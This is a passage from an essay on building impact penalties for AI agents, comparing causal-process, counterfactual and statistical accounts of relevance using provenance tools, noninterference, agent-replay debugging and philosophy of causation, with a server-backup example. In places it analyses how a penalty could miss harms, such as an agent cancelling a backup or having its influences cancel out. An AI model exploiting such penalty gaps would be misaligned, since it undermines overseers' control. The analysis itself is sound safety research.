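*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a problem called dependence explosion. A browser or email program may run for days and take in hundreds of pages or messages. The log records what the program read and what it later wrote, but not which input led to which output, so every output may depend on all the earlier inputs. In the paper's example, a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails in 29 minutes, and a harmful file arrived through a link in one of the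 emails. The graph built from the log linked the browser to 225 network connections, only one of which had supplied the file.

Simple ways of shrinking the graph failed to show where the file came from. The connection closest in time to the file's creation was to Google and was unrelated to the file. An older tool, which divided each program's run every time the program read from the network, reduced the graph from 354 links to 145 but also removed the path back to the email that started the chain of events.

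Lee and colleagues found that long-running programs spend most of their time in loops, and that each pass through the loop usually handles one request, message or click. All 94 long-running programs they examined had this structure. Their tool, BEEP, records where each pass begins and ends and treats it as a separate unit. It also records the memory locations through which work moves from one pass to another, which it finds by observing training runs. In the example, BEEP's graph had 23 links and still led back to the right email. They then had someone use a computer for 24 hours and worked backwards from 100 randomly chosen files. BEEP's graphs were on average 13.5 times smaller than those from the ordinary audit log.

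Another of their cases closely resembles the agent's log entry. An intruder had altered the history file where a shell (a command-line program) lists past commands. The shell read this file each time the user logged in, so the audit log linked it to everything the user did afterwards. The resulting graph contained 348 processes and 512 files. BEEP reduced it to 4 processes and 1 file, because no data had moved from the pass that read the history to the passes that started other programs. Leaving history files out of the graph would also have removed the false links, but it would have hidden the intruder's change.

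BEEP is good evidence for the process view. It removed hundreds of mere connections by describing the actual processes in more detail, without any comparison to what would have happened otherwise. But this worked because programmers had already designed the software so that one request would normally have little effect on the next. The air around the server isn't divided this way. Even in software, BEEP counts everything that a single pass reads as a possible source of everything that pass writes.

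Later systems relied on more than loops. *MPI*, from 2017, criticizes loop-based splitting for producing low-level graphs full of redundant detail and for needing training runs whose completeness is hard to ensure. It instead divides a program's run by high-level tasks that people mark in the program, so the division depends from the start on human judgment about what belongs together. Some other systems compare two runs of the same program, or record a run and replay it with finer tracking.

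The oversized graphs were a manageable nuisance for investigators, since a person can look at 225 connections and rule most of them out, whereas an impact penalty would include all 225 in its total.

### A branch not taken

In the five-line program, the backup setting depends on what the agent sends, even though it isn't copied or calculated from it. If the agent sends 0, line 5 switches the backup off. A simple tracker leaves the setting unlabelled because the word "off" comes from the program, not the agent. It would therefore miss the agent's cancellation of the backup, as a measure of heat does.

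A more careful tracker also labels anything the program writes after testing a labelled value. This works when the agent sends 0, because the program tests "space" and then writes "off" to the backup setting. When the agent sends 7, the test fails and the program skips that write, so the tracker has nothing to label, even though the backup stays on because the agent didn't send 0. Security researchers call this kind of dependence an implicit flow. Here the information passes through a branch that the program did not take, much as a prevention works through an event that did not happen.

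| The agent sends | Backup | Labelled by copying and calculating? | Labelled if tests count too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | no | yes |
| 7 | on | no | no |

One remedy is to read the program's text before running it and label every variable that either branch could change. The backup setting would then get a label in both cases. But the tracker would be relying on an instruction that never ran, and so on what would have happened with a different input. It would also label too much. If line 5 said "backup = on", the setting would get a label even though it would end up the same whatever the agent sent.

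Al-Saleh and Crandall acknowledge this when they define how much information flows through a test. They write that the amount depends on "all of the possible executions of the program that could have happened". Their tracker can only estimate the amount from the run it observes, so they need numbers such as 0.99.

### Noninterference

Computer security also has a definition of influence that doesn't follow processes at all. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what the public can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, restate it for a system described by the set T of all its possible runs. For every run t in T there must be another run t′ in T such that

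$$\text{secret inputs}(t') = \text{none} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{public events}(t') = \text{public events}(t)$$

In other words, removing the secret inputs must not change anything public. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) gives a version that is easier to apply to the server, in which any two runs that differ only in their secret inputs must look the same to the observer.

If the agent's number is the secret and the backup setting is the public output, the program fails the requirement, because sending 0 turns the backup off and sending 7 leaves it on. The branch not taken causes no difficulty, because the definition depends only on the program's results, not on how it reached them. A number that the program multiplies by zero causes no difficulty either, since it never changes the result.

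Clarkson and Schneider's main point is that noninterference is a property of a set of runs, not of any single run. Suppose the only record shows that the agent sent 7 and the backup stayed on. The five-line program would produce this record, but so would a program without line 5, in which the agent's number has no influence on the backup. Recording the voltages in the memory chips would give more detail about that run, but it would not show the result of sending 0 unless someone used the recording to work out what the program would do.

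They give a similar example with a secret bit. One system picks at random whether to output 0, 1 or the secret, so an observer might see a 0 or a 1 whatever the secret is. Another always outputs the secret, which gives it away. If the secret and the output are both 1, the run is possible in both systems, so the run alone doesn't show which system produced it.

As with Hall's enemy pilot, two situations can contain the same events and differ in what depends on what. For software, this difficulty has a practical solution, because someone can run the program again. Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who watches a system and may reset it at any time. For some versions of the requirement, the observer can show that a program fails by finding two runs that conflict, as the runs with 0 and 7 do. To show that a program passes, a verifier can join it to a copy of itself, give both the same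 public inputs and different secrets, and prove that their public outputs always agree, since testing a few pairs of runs would not be enough.

Noninterference is precise, but rigorous methods of enforcing it are not yet widely used in practice, according to the doctoral thesis *Flexible Information-Flow Control*. The thesis adds that taint tracking is more common but offers unclear guarantees.

Noninterference would also be too strict as an impact measure. It gives a yes or no answer about a whole system, and almost any useful agent would fail if the public could observe the server's temperature. The designer would therefore have to choose which outputs count. If only the project's data counted, the definition would correctly show that the data depend on the agent's choice, since they survive under options A and B but not under C. But it would not determine which option to penalize, because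 that requires a baseline.

### Which step of an agent's run caused the outcome?

Debugging tools for AI agents now face the same choice between reading a record and running something again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, considers a customer-support agent that wrongly issues a refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite message. The log contains every step, and the call to the tool is the one that moved the money. But the mistake was the decision before it. Shah notes that language models asked to find the responsible step by reading such records do badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark called Who&When. (A later paper by Mahale points out that this figure averages four different test conditions.)

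Shah's tool restores the agent's exact situation before a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and measures how often the outcome is bad. If choosing again at the decision step usually avoids the refund, the original decision mattered. The tool can also force a particular action or change what the agent saw.

Choosing an early step again also means choosing all the later ones again, so a harmless early step can seem to matter because the decisive step after it comes out differently. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which choosing again still makes a measurable difference. In a test with three artificial steps, this rule gave the correct answer, the middle step.

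When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the tool divides the responsibility between them. It holds different combinations of steps fixed and averages how much each step adds, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In a test where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received about 0. The tool's estimates summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

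*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that re-running a step can also mislead. In its test, each of four steps produces a 0 or a 1. Step 2 retrieves information, and step 4 acts on it, copying step 2's result nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4, while steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. In one run, steps 2 and 4 both produced a 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how much the outcome changes on average when each step's result is chosen again. In one column, the later steps get new random numbers, and in the other they reuse those from the original run.

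| Step | Role | Effect with new random numbers | Effect with the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | retrieves information | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | none | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | acts on it | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With new random numbers, the useless step 1 looks exactly as important as the decisive step 2. Mahale proves that this happens on every run of the test, so no threshold on the size of the effect could distinguish the two steps. Reusing the random numbers fixes this, because the original run and the new one then differ only in the step in question and whatever follows from it.

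But the improved measure fails in about one run in ten. When step 4 reverses step 2's result, the two always add up to 1, and the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 2 does. Step 2's measured effect is then zero, even though changing it while holding step 4 fixed would move the outcome by 0.25 on average. An agent would avoid a penalty based on this measure whenever two of its influences cancelled out.

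Mahale also ran Shah's rule on 60 runs of the test, and it selected step 4 every time. In 52 of those runs, step 2 had the largest effect under reused random numbers. Mahale does not call either answer wrong. Shah's rule identifies where the outcome became settled, while the other measure identifies whose choice accounted for the difference. The designer of a penalty would have to decide which of these the agent should be held responsible for.

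Choosing a step again also fails to measure the effect of an action that the agent always takes in a given situation. The second choice is the same as the first, so the measured effect is zero however important the action was. When Mahale made step 4 always copy step 2, every measured effect of step 4 became exactly zero. A penalty based on this method would likewise miss the impact on the data of an agent that reliably cancelled the backup. The engineer could force a different action instead, but that again requires choosing a baseline.

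### Re-running a program and re-running the world

These results come from small artificial tests with known answers. Mahale published a design for an experiment on a live system but had no suitable system to run it on. Shah's demonstrations replace the agent's tools with imitations, and the method does not cover tools with real side effects, which are the effects an impact penalty is meant to measure.

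Even an agent that only writes text is hard to rerun exactly. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a language model answered one prompt 1,000 times on a setting meant to remove randomness. It gave 80 different answers, identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). The varying load on the computers caused the differences, and specially written software removed them. An exact rerun also requires a record of the random numbers behind each choice, but most monitoring tools provide only a list of steps.

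Even when both runs reuse those numbers, an engineer has to decide how to match their choices once their text differs, because the model then assigns different probabilities to the next token. Mahale compared matching methods on artificial probabilities that differed by 18%. The best method made the two runs agree 82% of the time. In one setting with 100,000 possible tokens, a simpler method that gave both runs the same random number made them agree only 0.4% of the time. The estimated effect of a step could therefore depend partly on how the engineer pairs the runs.

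An engineer could copy the whole server, run options B and C on the copies, and check a week later whether anyone can restore the data. That would settle the disk-space example far better than counting joules. But the copies wouldn't include the administrator who might read the log and restart the backup, or the people who need the data. As an agent's actions reach further outside the machine, the engineer has to base more of the comparison on a model of the world instead of a second run.

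Experiments can estimate effects without re-running anything. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran agents on simulated tasks and chose at random, with even odds, whether to intervene at each eligible point. In a retail task, for example, they intervened by reviewing the agent's next tool call before it took effect. By comparing many runs, they estimated how much a review at a given kind of step changed the final result. Reviewing several groups of order-handling actions made success more likely. In another set of tasks, the effect varied with the agent and the ability being tested.

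This method measures dependence from real events, but only as an average over many similar cases. To learn what cancelling a backup does, a designer would have to randomly allow some agents to cancel real backups and stop others, then wait for disks to fail. The result would be the average effect of a cancellation, which would not show whether a particular server had a spare copy of its data. There would be nothing to average for an action that happens only once.

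## Can relevance be added without counterfactuals?

Rerunning a program shows what an action mattered to, but only by comparing the actual run with another one, and the process-based penalty was supposed to avoid such comparisons. Philosophers have proposed several other rules that might separate relevant traces from irrelevant ones. Four links make a useful test of them:

- the blue chalk spot and the sunk eight ball
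- the agent's log entry and the disk failure a week later
- the heat from deleting files (option B) and the same disk failure
- the air that the server disturbs and a storm next month

A good rule should exclude the chalk and the log entry, and also the heat unless it hastened the failure. A designer would also want the rule to exclude the disturbed air, since nobody can foresee which of the agent's options leads to a storm.

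### Marks that a process could carry

Salmon's 1984 definition of transmitting a mark, which Hitchcock quotes in full, starts with a process that would keep some characteristic Q unchanged if nothing interfered. A single local interaction at point A then changes Q to Q′. The process transmits this mark to a later point B if, without further interventions, it has Q′ at B and everywhere between A and B.

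Salmon (1994), in *Causality without Counterfactuals*, explains why the definition needs the word "would". He credits the philosopher Nancy Cartwright with the example that persuaded him. A rotating lamp in the middle of a round building casts a white spot that travels along the wall. Someone holds a red filter at the wall, and the spot turns red there. Normally it would be white again just past the filter. But if someone else put a red lens on the lamp a few nanoseconds earlier, the spot stays red all the way around, as if it were carrying a mark from the filter. To exclude this case, Salmon had to require that the spot would have stayed white without the filter.

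Philip Kitcher, another critic, concluded that the counterfactuals were "the heart of the theory" and that Salmon could in principle do without the processes. Froeyman defends the same conclusion in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*. He argues that Salmon calls a process causal because it can take part in causal interactions, and treats its ability to carry a mark only as a sign of this. The theory therefore rests on its definition of an interaction. That definition is counterfactual, because two billiard balls interact only if each then moves differently from how it would have moved had they not met. Froeyman infers that the theory's basic causal relation is counterfactual dependence, which seems right about the 1984 definitions.

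Even so, these counterfactuals don't help with relevance, because the chalk spot is as good a mark as the cue ball's momentum. The log entry also passes the test, since it stays on the disk as a pattern of magnetized patches. The heat passes for as long as the disk stays warm. The air passes too, because a disturbed molecule keeps its new direction until it collides with another molecule and changes that one's direction. A designer could ask instead whether the disk would have failed without the log entry. That gives the right answer, but it is a plain counterfactual that doesn't use marks.

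Salmon kept marks as an experimental method. A radioactive tracer, for example, shows where a substance has gone. The labels in taint tracking do the same for data and have the same limitation.

### A difference in probability

In the same paper, Salmon tried to settle a question of relevance without counterfactuals. A baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment, and the window shatters. Salmon compares amounts of momentum to show that the baseball broke it. He rejects the explanation that the window would have stayed whole without the baseball, because it uses a counterfactual. After the collision, the ball and the pieces of glass together have about as much momentum as the ball had before. A 145-gram ball moving at 40 meters per second has a momentum of 5.8 kilogram-meters per second, while a nitrogen molecule in the air has about 2 × 10⁻²³, which is too little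 to have supplied the momentum of the glass.

This method would reject the chalk, which contributes almost no momentum to the eight ball. It would also reject the disturbed air, since a server supplies hardly any of a storm's energy. But it works only when a cause supplies what the effect contains. A worn bearing matters even though, like Maxwell's spark, it supplies hardly any of the energy involved in what follows.

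Three years later, in *Causality and explanation*, Salmon accepted Hitchcock's criticism. He compared his theory to a map of a telephone network that shows the lines and connections but not the messages. He now held that C can help explain B only if a causal process connects them and, in the circumstances A, P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A and not C). The second condition came from his 1971 theory. Salmon admitted that he had made a mistake by emphasizing the need for processes and almost ignoring the need for statistics. Hitchcock had suggested combining the two approaches, but only as an idea worth exploring.

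The window case now has a statistical answer. When the baseball hits the glass, air molecules and sound waves from the players' shouts are hitting it too. But windows very seldom shatter when only air or shouting reaches them. Salmon stresses that these are observed frequencies, not speculation.

The process requirement is meant to exclude coincidences. In an example Salmon credits to Ellis Crasnow, a businesswoman usually takes the eight o'clock bus but sometimes takes the seven o'clock one. On those days, a colleague from another site is there to meet her and someone has brewed fresh coffee. Catching the early bus is statistically relevant to the coffee being brewed, but Salmon says no process connects the two. The real cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before.

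The statistical requirement deals well with the chalk and the log entry, because balls with a blue spot go into the pocket as often as clean balls struck the same way, and disks presumably fail as often with the entry as without it. The heat is harder to handle. If 0.40% of disks fail in a given week but 0.42% of those warmed by a large deletion do, the heat counts as relevant, even though an engineer would have to compare about 1.6 million servers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The designer would probably want to ignore very small differences or weight each trace by the size of the difference.

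The rule rejects the disturbed air only if the designer describes the weather coarsely. Across many servers, a storm next month should then be as likely after B as after C. But Salmon requires the circumstances A and the factor C to define a homogeneous group, meaning one that no other relevant factor divides, and this doesn't obviously allow a coarse description. If physics is deterministic, the members of such a group may have to share the position and motion of every air molecule. Each action then either leads to the storm or doesn't, so the probabilities are 0 or 1, and a log entry could change the probability from one to the other.

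The process requirement also excludes less than it seems to. The seven o'clock bus makes a noise, and sound travels ten kilometers in about half a minute, so a chain of collisions probably connects the bus to the office before anyone brews the coffee. Salmon could ignore this chain as too faint to matter, but that is already a judgment about relevance. Woodward's smoker raises a similar problem. Yellow fingers and coughs are linked both statistically and physically, so they meet both requirements. The correlation disappears once smokers and nonsmokers are in separate groups, so whether yellow fingers count as relevant to coughs depends mostly on the choice of A.

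The data loss under option C, where the agent cancels the backup, meets both requirements by accident. Cancelling the backup makes permanent loss more likely, and some of the 200 joules of heat that C releases reach the main disk before it fails. If the designer excluded this stray heat as a mere connection, the rule would not count the data loss.

The formula contains no counterfactual, only probabilities that someone can estimate by counting. But Salmon says that the two are closely related. If B happened, and in circumstances A it never happens without C, then B would not have happened without C. He calls this counterfactual a limiting case of statistical relevance. It is the case in which

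$$P(B \mid A \text{ and not } C) = 0$$

He adds that controlled experiments can often test both kinds of claim. He still objects to counterfactuals that people can evaluate only by comparing intuitions about how near possible worlds are. In 1994 he refused to say that the window would have stayed whole without the baseball, but he now calls this statement "relatively unproblematic".

### Dowe's causal thread

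Dowe tried to exclude irrelevant connections using only physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the rule he added in his 2000 book. It applies to facts of the form "object a has amount q of a conserved quantity". A causal connection, or thread, links two such facts if causal processes and interactions run between them and two conditions hold:

- **Changes:** wherever the chain moves from one object or quantity to another, it does so at an interaction that changes the quantities concerned.
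- **Single law:** if an interaction exchanges more than one conserved quantity, a single law of nature governs the changes.

Suppose a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge that doesn't affect its path and then hits another ball. The charging and the collision are both interactions, and the rolling ball is a process that connects them. But no interaction along the way links the ball's charge to its momentum. There is no thread, so the charge correctly comes out as irrelevant to the collision.

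The single-law condition is meant to exclude coincidences. Miguel and Paruelo describe two billiard balls that collide at the instant one of them emits an alpha particle, a fragment of an atomic nucleus. No single law governs these two unrelated exchanges, so the condition excludes this case. But according to the encyclopedia, the condition fails in another of their cases, in which both events exchange the same quantity.

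The chalk spot is harder to handle than the charge because "someone chalked the ball" doesn't describe an amount of any conserved quantity, so someone has to translate it before the rule can apply. No conserved quantity corresponds to the color blue, and a translation into mass may make the rule give the wrong answer. Five milligrams of chalk add about 0.003% to the mass of a 170-gram ball, which slightly increases its momentum at a given speed. A thread could then run from the chalk to the pocket. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that such translations will work even in purely physical cases like this one, and economics and psychology have no conservation laws to translate into.

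Whether the log entry counts as relevant also depends on how it is translated into physical terms. Its magnetized patches don't turn into wear on the bearing, so they resemble the ball's charge. But writing the entry requires the disk's arm to move, and the arm pushes back on the frame that holds the bearing, an ordinary exchange of momentum. The heat is probably connected to the wear too, because warming a bearing expands its metal and changes how its parts press together.

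The disturbed air passes this test most easily. Molecules exchange momentum at each collision, so an unbroken chain can connect the server's fan to next month's storm without switching from one quantity to another.

Dowe's rule doesn't contain a counterfactual or compare the actual case with any other, but it does rely on laws of nature. Salmon had warned in 1994 that defining conserved quantities through laws would replace the problem of counterfactuals with the problem of distinguishing laws from generalizations that merely happen to be true. A common way to distinguish them is that a law also covers cases that didn't occur. Salmon avoided this problem by defining a conserved quantity as one that doesn't change, whether or not a law guarantees it. Dowe's rule can't avoid laws so easily, because it has to distinguish one law from two laws that apply at the same moment.

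### What makes a quantity conserved?

Salmon's phrase needs a qualification, because a baseball's momentum changes whenever something hits it. Momentum stays constant only in a closed system. Hitchcock objects that this is circular, since the definition of a closed system seems to rely on causal interactions, which the theory was supposed to define.

Hitchcock's discussion also suggests that conserved quantities bring in a counterfactual. When two pulses of light cross, each one's position changes, but would have changed anyway. Salmon's 1984 definition needed a counterfactual to exclude this case. A definition based on conserved quantities doesn't need one because, as Hitchcock puts it, any change in them "would not have happened otherwise". This definition may work only because that counterfactual is always true.

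Dowe proposed that a system is closed with respect to energy if there is no net flow of energy into or out of it. Choi (2003), in *The Conserved Quantity Theory of Causation and Closed Systems*, replies that "flow" makes sense only for a quantity that is already conserved. Physicists speak of a flow of energy or charge, but not of a flow of speed. Choi also argues that a closed system can still have interactions. A freely falling body interacts with gravity, which changes its momentum but not its total energy, so it is closed with respect to energy and open with respect to momentum.

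Choi's own definition uses only rates of change. If Q_in is the amount of a quantity inside a system and Q_out is the amount in the rest of the world, the system is open with respect to that quantity exactly when

$$\frac{dQ_{\text{in}}}{dt} = -\frac{dQ_{\text{out}}}{dt} \neq 0$$

and closed otherwise. For example, a warm disk in a switched-off server loses energy exactly as fast as its surroundings gain it, so it is open with respect to energy. A quantity is conserved if the amount in a closed system never changes. In other words, whenever the amount inside a system changes, the amount outside changes equally in the opposite direction.

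This definition mentions neither interactions nor what would have happened. But Choi admits that his argument for it assumes, without a strong defense, that energy is conserved in a whole system exactly when it is conserved in each part. The definition would also be hard to apply directly, because Q_out covers the entire rest of the world.

In *The Conserved Quantity Theory Defended* (2000), Dowe answered the charge of circularity by describing his theory as primarily an empirical account of causation, not an analysis of the concept. In *Problems for the Conserved Quantity Theory* (2009), Hitchcock argues that the theory must avoid circularity and give conserved quantities a role that isn't redundant, and that it does not succeed.

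If Choi is right, a designer can define processes and interactions without counterfactuals. But those definitions don't show which of the cue ball's conserved quantities mattered. Froeyman argues that Dowe's theory, without its unnecessary terms, is much the same as David Fair's 1979 theory, on which causation is a transfer of energy or momentum. Such transfers happen nearly everywhere, so a penalty based on them would face the original objection.

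### Laws that link properties

Laws could also identify which property of the cause mattered. The law of conservation of momentum links the cue ball's momentum to the eight ball's, whereas no familiar law involves blue spots. Under this rule, a feature F of the cause is relevant to a feature G of the effect if a process connects the two events and a law links F to G.

An example in Hitchcock's paper causes trouble for this rule. He explains the pool shot using the "law" that momentum is conserved in systems containing objects with blue spots. The statement is true and mentions the spot. Hitchcock grants that someone might deny that it is a law, but a designer who excludes it because the blue spot is superfluous has already made a judgment about relevance.

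Kistler, who has developed a transmission theory of his own, gives laws a different role in his 2025 book. Laws about how energy and other conserved quantities travel explain what it means to transmit them, and therefore what makes a process causal. He says that a law linking two properties is not enough for causation. The period T of a simple pendulum depends on its length L and the strength of gravity g:

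$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

The same law lets us calculate the length from the period, but the period certainly doesn't cause the length.

Kistler relies on difference-making to account for relevance. In an example he takes from Stuart Glennan, Bob's cough wakes Carol. This is true because a physical process runs from Bob to Carol and because coughing makes a difference to waking. Kistler says that probabilities, counterfactuals or causal models (equations that show how some variables depend on others) can express this difference. His account therefore compares cases explicitly instead of trying to derive relevance from processes and laws alone.

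Kistler also answers the objection that transmission is everywhere. He says that many of the resulting causal claims are true but not worth mentioning, and that the effect we ask about determines which process is relevant. If we ask why Peter stood up, the relevant process is the physiological and psychological one that ended with him standing. This helps us choose between processes, but it helps less with choosing between features of the same process. Suppose Peter stood up because Mary asked him to. As Kistler acknowledges, what matters is that Peter understood her request, and the transmission of energy seems beside the point. Similarly, an administrator responds to the wording of a log entry, and no law of physics links that wording to the response.

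For the disk failure, a rule based on laws would probably exclude the log entry, since no obvious law links magnetized patches to a worn bearing. It would include the heat, because laws of thermal expansion link temperature to the shape of the bearing. It would also include the disturbed air, because the laws of fluid motion link today's wind to next month's storm.

The rule needn't mention counterfactuals, but a law written as an equation covers many cases besides the actual one. The pendulum formula gives a period of about two seconds for a one-meter pendulum and about one second for one a quarter as long. Hitchcock reports that Woodward requires an explanatory law to contain variables, so that changing their values yields different outcomes.

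### Removing a factor from an argument

In his 2008 book *Depth*, the philosopher Michael Strevens tests relevance by removing premises from an explanation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He starts with an argument whose premises describe the causal influences on an event and whose conclusion is that the event happened. A premise is irrelevant if the conclusion still follows without it. We then weaken each remaining premise wherever the conclusion would still follow.

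For the pool shot, the argument might have these premises:

1. The cue ball has a momentum of 0.5 kilogram-meters per second toward the eight ball.
2. The cue ball has a blue spot.
3. The eight ball and the pocket lie on the cue ball's line of travel.
4. The laws of collision and friction hold.

We can still infer that the eight ball goes in if we leave out the blue spot, but not if we leave out the momentum. The argument doesn't require the exact figure of 0.5, so we can replace it with a range of values that would all sink the ball.

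Unlike Dowe, Strevens can use broad outcomes such as "the window shattered". The exact way it shattered depends on many physical details, but we can leave most of them out if we only want to explain why it shattered at all. On the server, "the disk fails within a week" follows from the worn bearing, so we can leave out both the heat and the log entry. If the outcome were the exact second of the failure, we might have to include the heat.

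Whether the disturbance to the air counts as relevant likewise depends on the outcome. To deduce that a particular storm occurs on a particular day next month, we might need an extremely detailed description of today's air, including the disturbance from writing the log entry. But we can deduce that there will be a storm somewhere on Earth next month from much more general facts, without mentioning the log entry.

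One way to test whether a premise is relevant is to remove it from the argument, which is different from assuming that it was false. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. An argument from Suzy's throw to the broken bottle can leave Billy out. Without her throw, the remaining premises don't imply that the bottle breaks, so her throw was relevant, even though the bottle would have broken anyway. A penalty based on this test could still apply to each of two AI systems that would have done the same job. It also wouldn't need a baseline, because the test doesn't depend on what Suzy would have done instead.

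Strevens has to limit how far we can weaken a premise. Otherwise, "a rock hit the window" could become "a rock or a sonic boom hit the window". He therefore requires the possibilities covered by one premise to be close neighbors according to the underlying physics. The encyclopedia questions whether physics provides an objective basis for such judgments. Strevens seems able to exclude the late rock in cases like Suzy and Billy's only if the two throws are not close neighbors, even when the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow very similar paths.

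The test can identify the harm in option C. The data loss follows from the disk failure and the absence of another copy, and we need the agent's command to explain why there is no other copy. However, Strevens leaves open how to define the causal influences that the test starts from. He would accept conserved quantities, counterfactuals or interventions (experimental changes to one factor). If the designer uses only conserved quantities, the test again misses the harm.

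The encyclopedia distinguishes Strevens's test from counterfactual and statistical accounts of relevance, but the test still applies to more than the actual case. If what happens to the eight ball follows without the premise about the blue spot, it follows for every ball that meets the other premises, with or without a spot. The argument therefore covers many hypothetical shots as well as the one Pennsylvania Slims played.

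### Which rules avoid a comparison?

| Rule | Counterfactual in the wording? | What it compares | What a learning agent would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark transmission | yes | a process with and without an interaction | experiments that mark processes and follow them |
| Process plus statistical relevance | no | cases with and without a factor | records of many similar cases of both kinds |
| Causal thread | no | nothing | a record of exchanges of conserved quantities, and the laws that govern them |
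| Laws linking properties | not necessarily | different values of a variable | known laws, or varied data from which to learn them |
| Removing a premise | no | an argument with and without a premise | a model that predicts the outcome |

Kistler's own account uses laws and processes but adds an explicit requirement of difference-making. Of the other rules, only Dowe's thread avoids comparison altogether, and it would connect almost everything the server does to next month's storms. It also requires data on collisions between individual molecules, which no agent could collect.

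A purely physical rule might still work, but there is a general reason to doubt it. Whether a feature matters depends on what happens when it varies, and a single history contains only one version of each event. Noninterference, a property of programs, raises the same difficulty.

Avoiding counterfactuals in the wording still has some practical value. An engineer with records from 10,000 servers can estimate how often data loss follows a cancelled backup without having to imagine anything. An agent's own records may be less useful. If the agent cancels the backup whenever the second disk is nearly full, it never observes a nearly full disk (A) without a cancellation (C), and the probability it needs is undefined:

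$$P(B \mid A \text{ and not } C) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and not } C)}{P(A \text{ and not } C)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

Using other servers' records would fill the gap but might mislead the agent. For example, administrators may cancel backups mainly on old servers, whose disks are more likely to fail anyway. The agent would then have to compare servers of the same age, or choose its actions at random in some cases, as in a controlled experiment.

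Strevens's test replaces the many cases with a model, but checking whether an outcome still follows can be difficult. The log entry's 800 bits allow 2⁸⁰⁰ possible contents. An agent with a simulator could try only a few of them, so it would need either a proof or a good reason to think that the others make no difference. It would also have to learn the model. If every server in its training data had a backup, it could not learn from the data alone that a disk failure without a backup means permanent loss.

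## If counterfactuals are brought back, what is gained and which problems return?

A designer who stops trying to avoid counterfactuals can combine them with processes. Under a combined penalty, the agent pays for a change only if it meets two conditions. The link condition requires a chain of causal processes from the agent's action to the change. The difference condition requires that things would have turned out otherwise if the agent had taken the baseline action. The score is then

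$$\text{score}(a) = \text{task reward}(a) - \lambda \sum_i L_i(a)\,D_i(a)$$

where i runs over the variables the designer has chosen to watch. L is 1 if causal processes link action a to the variable, and 0 if they don't. D is 1 if the variable ends up with a different value than it would have had under the baseline action, and 0 if the value is the same.

The difference condition removes the connections that Hitchcock objected to. The eight ball would have gone into the pocket even without the blue spot, and the main disk would have failed even without the log entry, so D is 0 in both cases.

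In the server example, suppose the baseline is doing nothing, λ is 20, and the only variable is whether someone can read the project's data next week, after the main disk fails.

| Option | Task reward | Data readable next week? | Score with the difference condition alone | Score with both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: do nothing | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| B: delete temporary files | 10 | yes | 10 | 10 |
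| C: cancel the nightly backup | 10 | no | −10 | 10 |

With the difference condition alone, the agent deletes the temporary files, and this choice no longer depends on how many joules the backup job uses. Adding the link condition undoes this improvement. The loss under C is a case of double prevention, so no process connects the cancelled backup to the lost data, and the agent is not penalized for it. The designer could count the stray heat that reaches the main disk as a link, but stray heat links the agent to almost everything nearby, so L would nearly always be 1 and the condition would have almost no effect.

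The choice of variable matters even more. Suppose the designer tracks the positions of the atmosphere's roughly 10⁴⁴ air molecules. A week later, nearly all of them are somewhere different under B or C than under A. Collisions also link them to the server, so they meet both conditions. B and C therefore incur almost the same penalty, as they did when every trace counted equally, and the penalty again either leaves the choice between them open or rules out both.

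Measuring how far each molecule moves doesn't help either. Arbital considers adding up the distance between each atom's position and where it would have been if the AI had done nothing. Once the air has mixed thoroughly, the totals are about equal for B and C. The measure also gives the agent no reason to avoid arranging the air to suit itself, since the molecules would have ended up somewhere else anyway.

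### Dependence without a change in probability

The molecules cause trouble because their positions really do depend on what the agent does. Park explains how this kind of dependence differs from the kind people usually care about. A butterfly flaps its wings in Brazil, and a month later a tornado strikes Texas. If the weather is chaotic, the tornado very probably would not have occurred without the flap. Yet the flap did not make a tornado any more likely:

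$$P(\text{tornado} \mid \text{flap}, k) \approx P(\text{tornado} \mid \text{no flap}, k) \approx P(\text{tornado})$$

Here k is the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere.

These claims are compatible because one is about a particular flap and the other is about flapping in general. A butterfly can flap or sit still in countless slightly different ways, and about the same tiny fraction of each leads to the tornado. Park compares those tornado-causing cases to sprinkles scattered finely through two cookies. The actual flap happened to be one of them, but almost any other movement, or none, would not have led to the tornado.

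Suppose a town has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a storm on a given day next month, whichever option the server agent chooses. The agent chooses B, and the storm arrives. Had it done nothing, the chance of no storm would have been 99.9%. A penalty calculated after the event would therefore count the storm against the agent, along with nearly every other rare weather event that month. A penalty based on probabilities beforehand would add nothing for the storm, because its chance was 1 in 1,000 under both B and inaction.

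Park contrasts the butterfly with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze may pass tiny amounts of conserved quantities to the tornado, but the tornado would strike however he sneezed, and even if he didn't. This is a mere connection in Hitchcock's sense, like the heat that reaches a disk with a worn bearing. The difference condition excludes the sneeze but not the butterfly's flap, which made a difference that nobody could predict or use.

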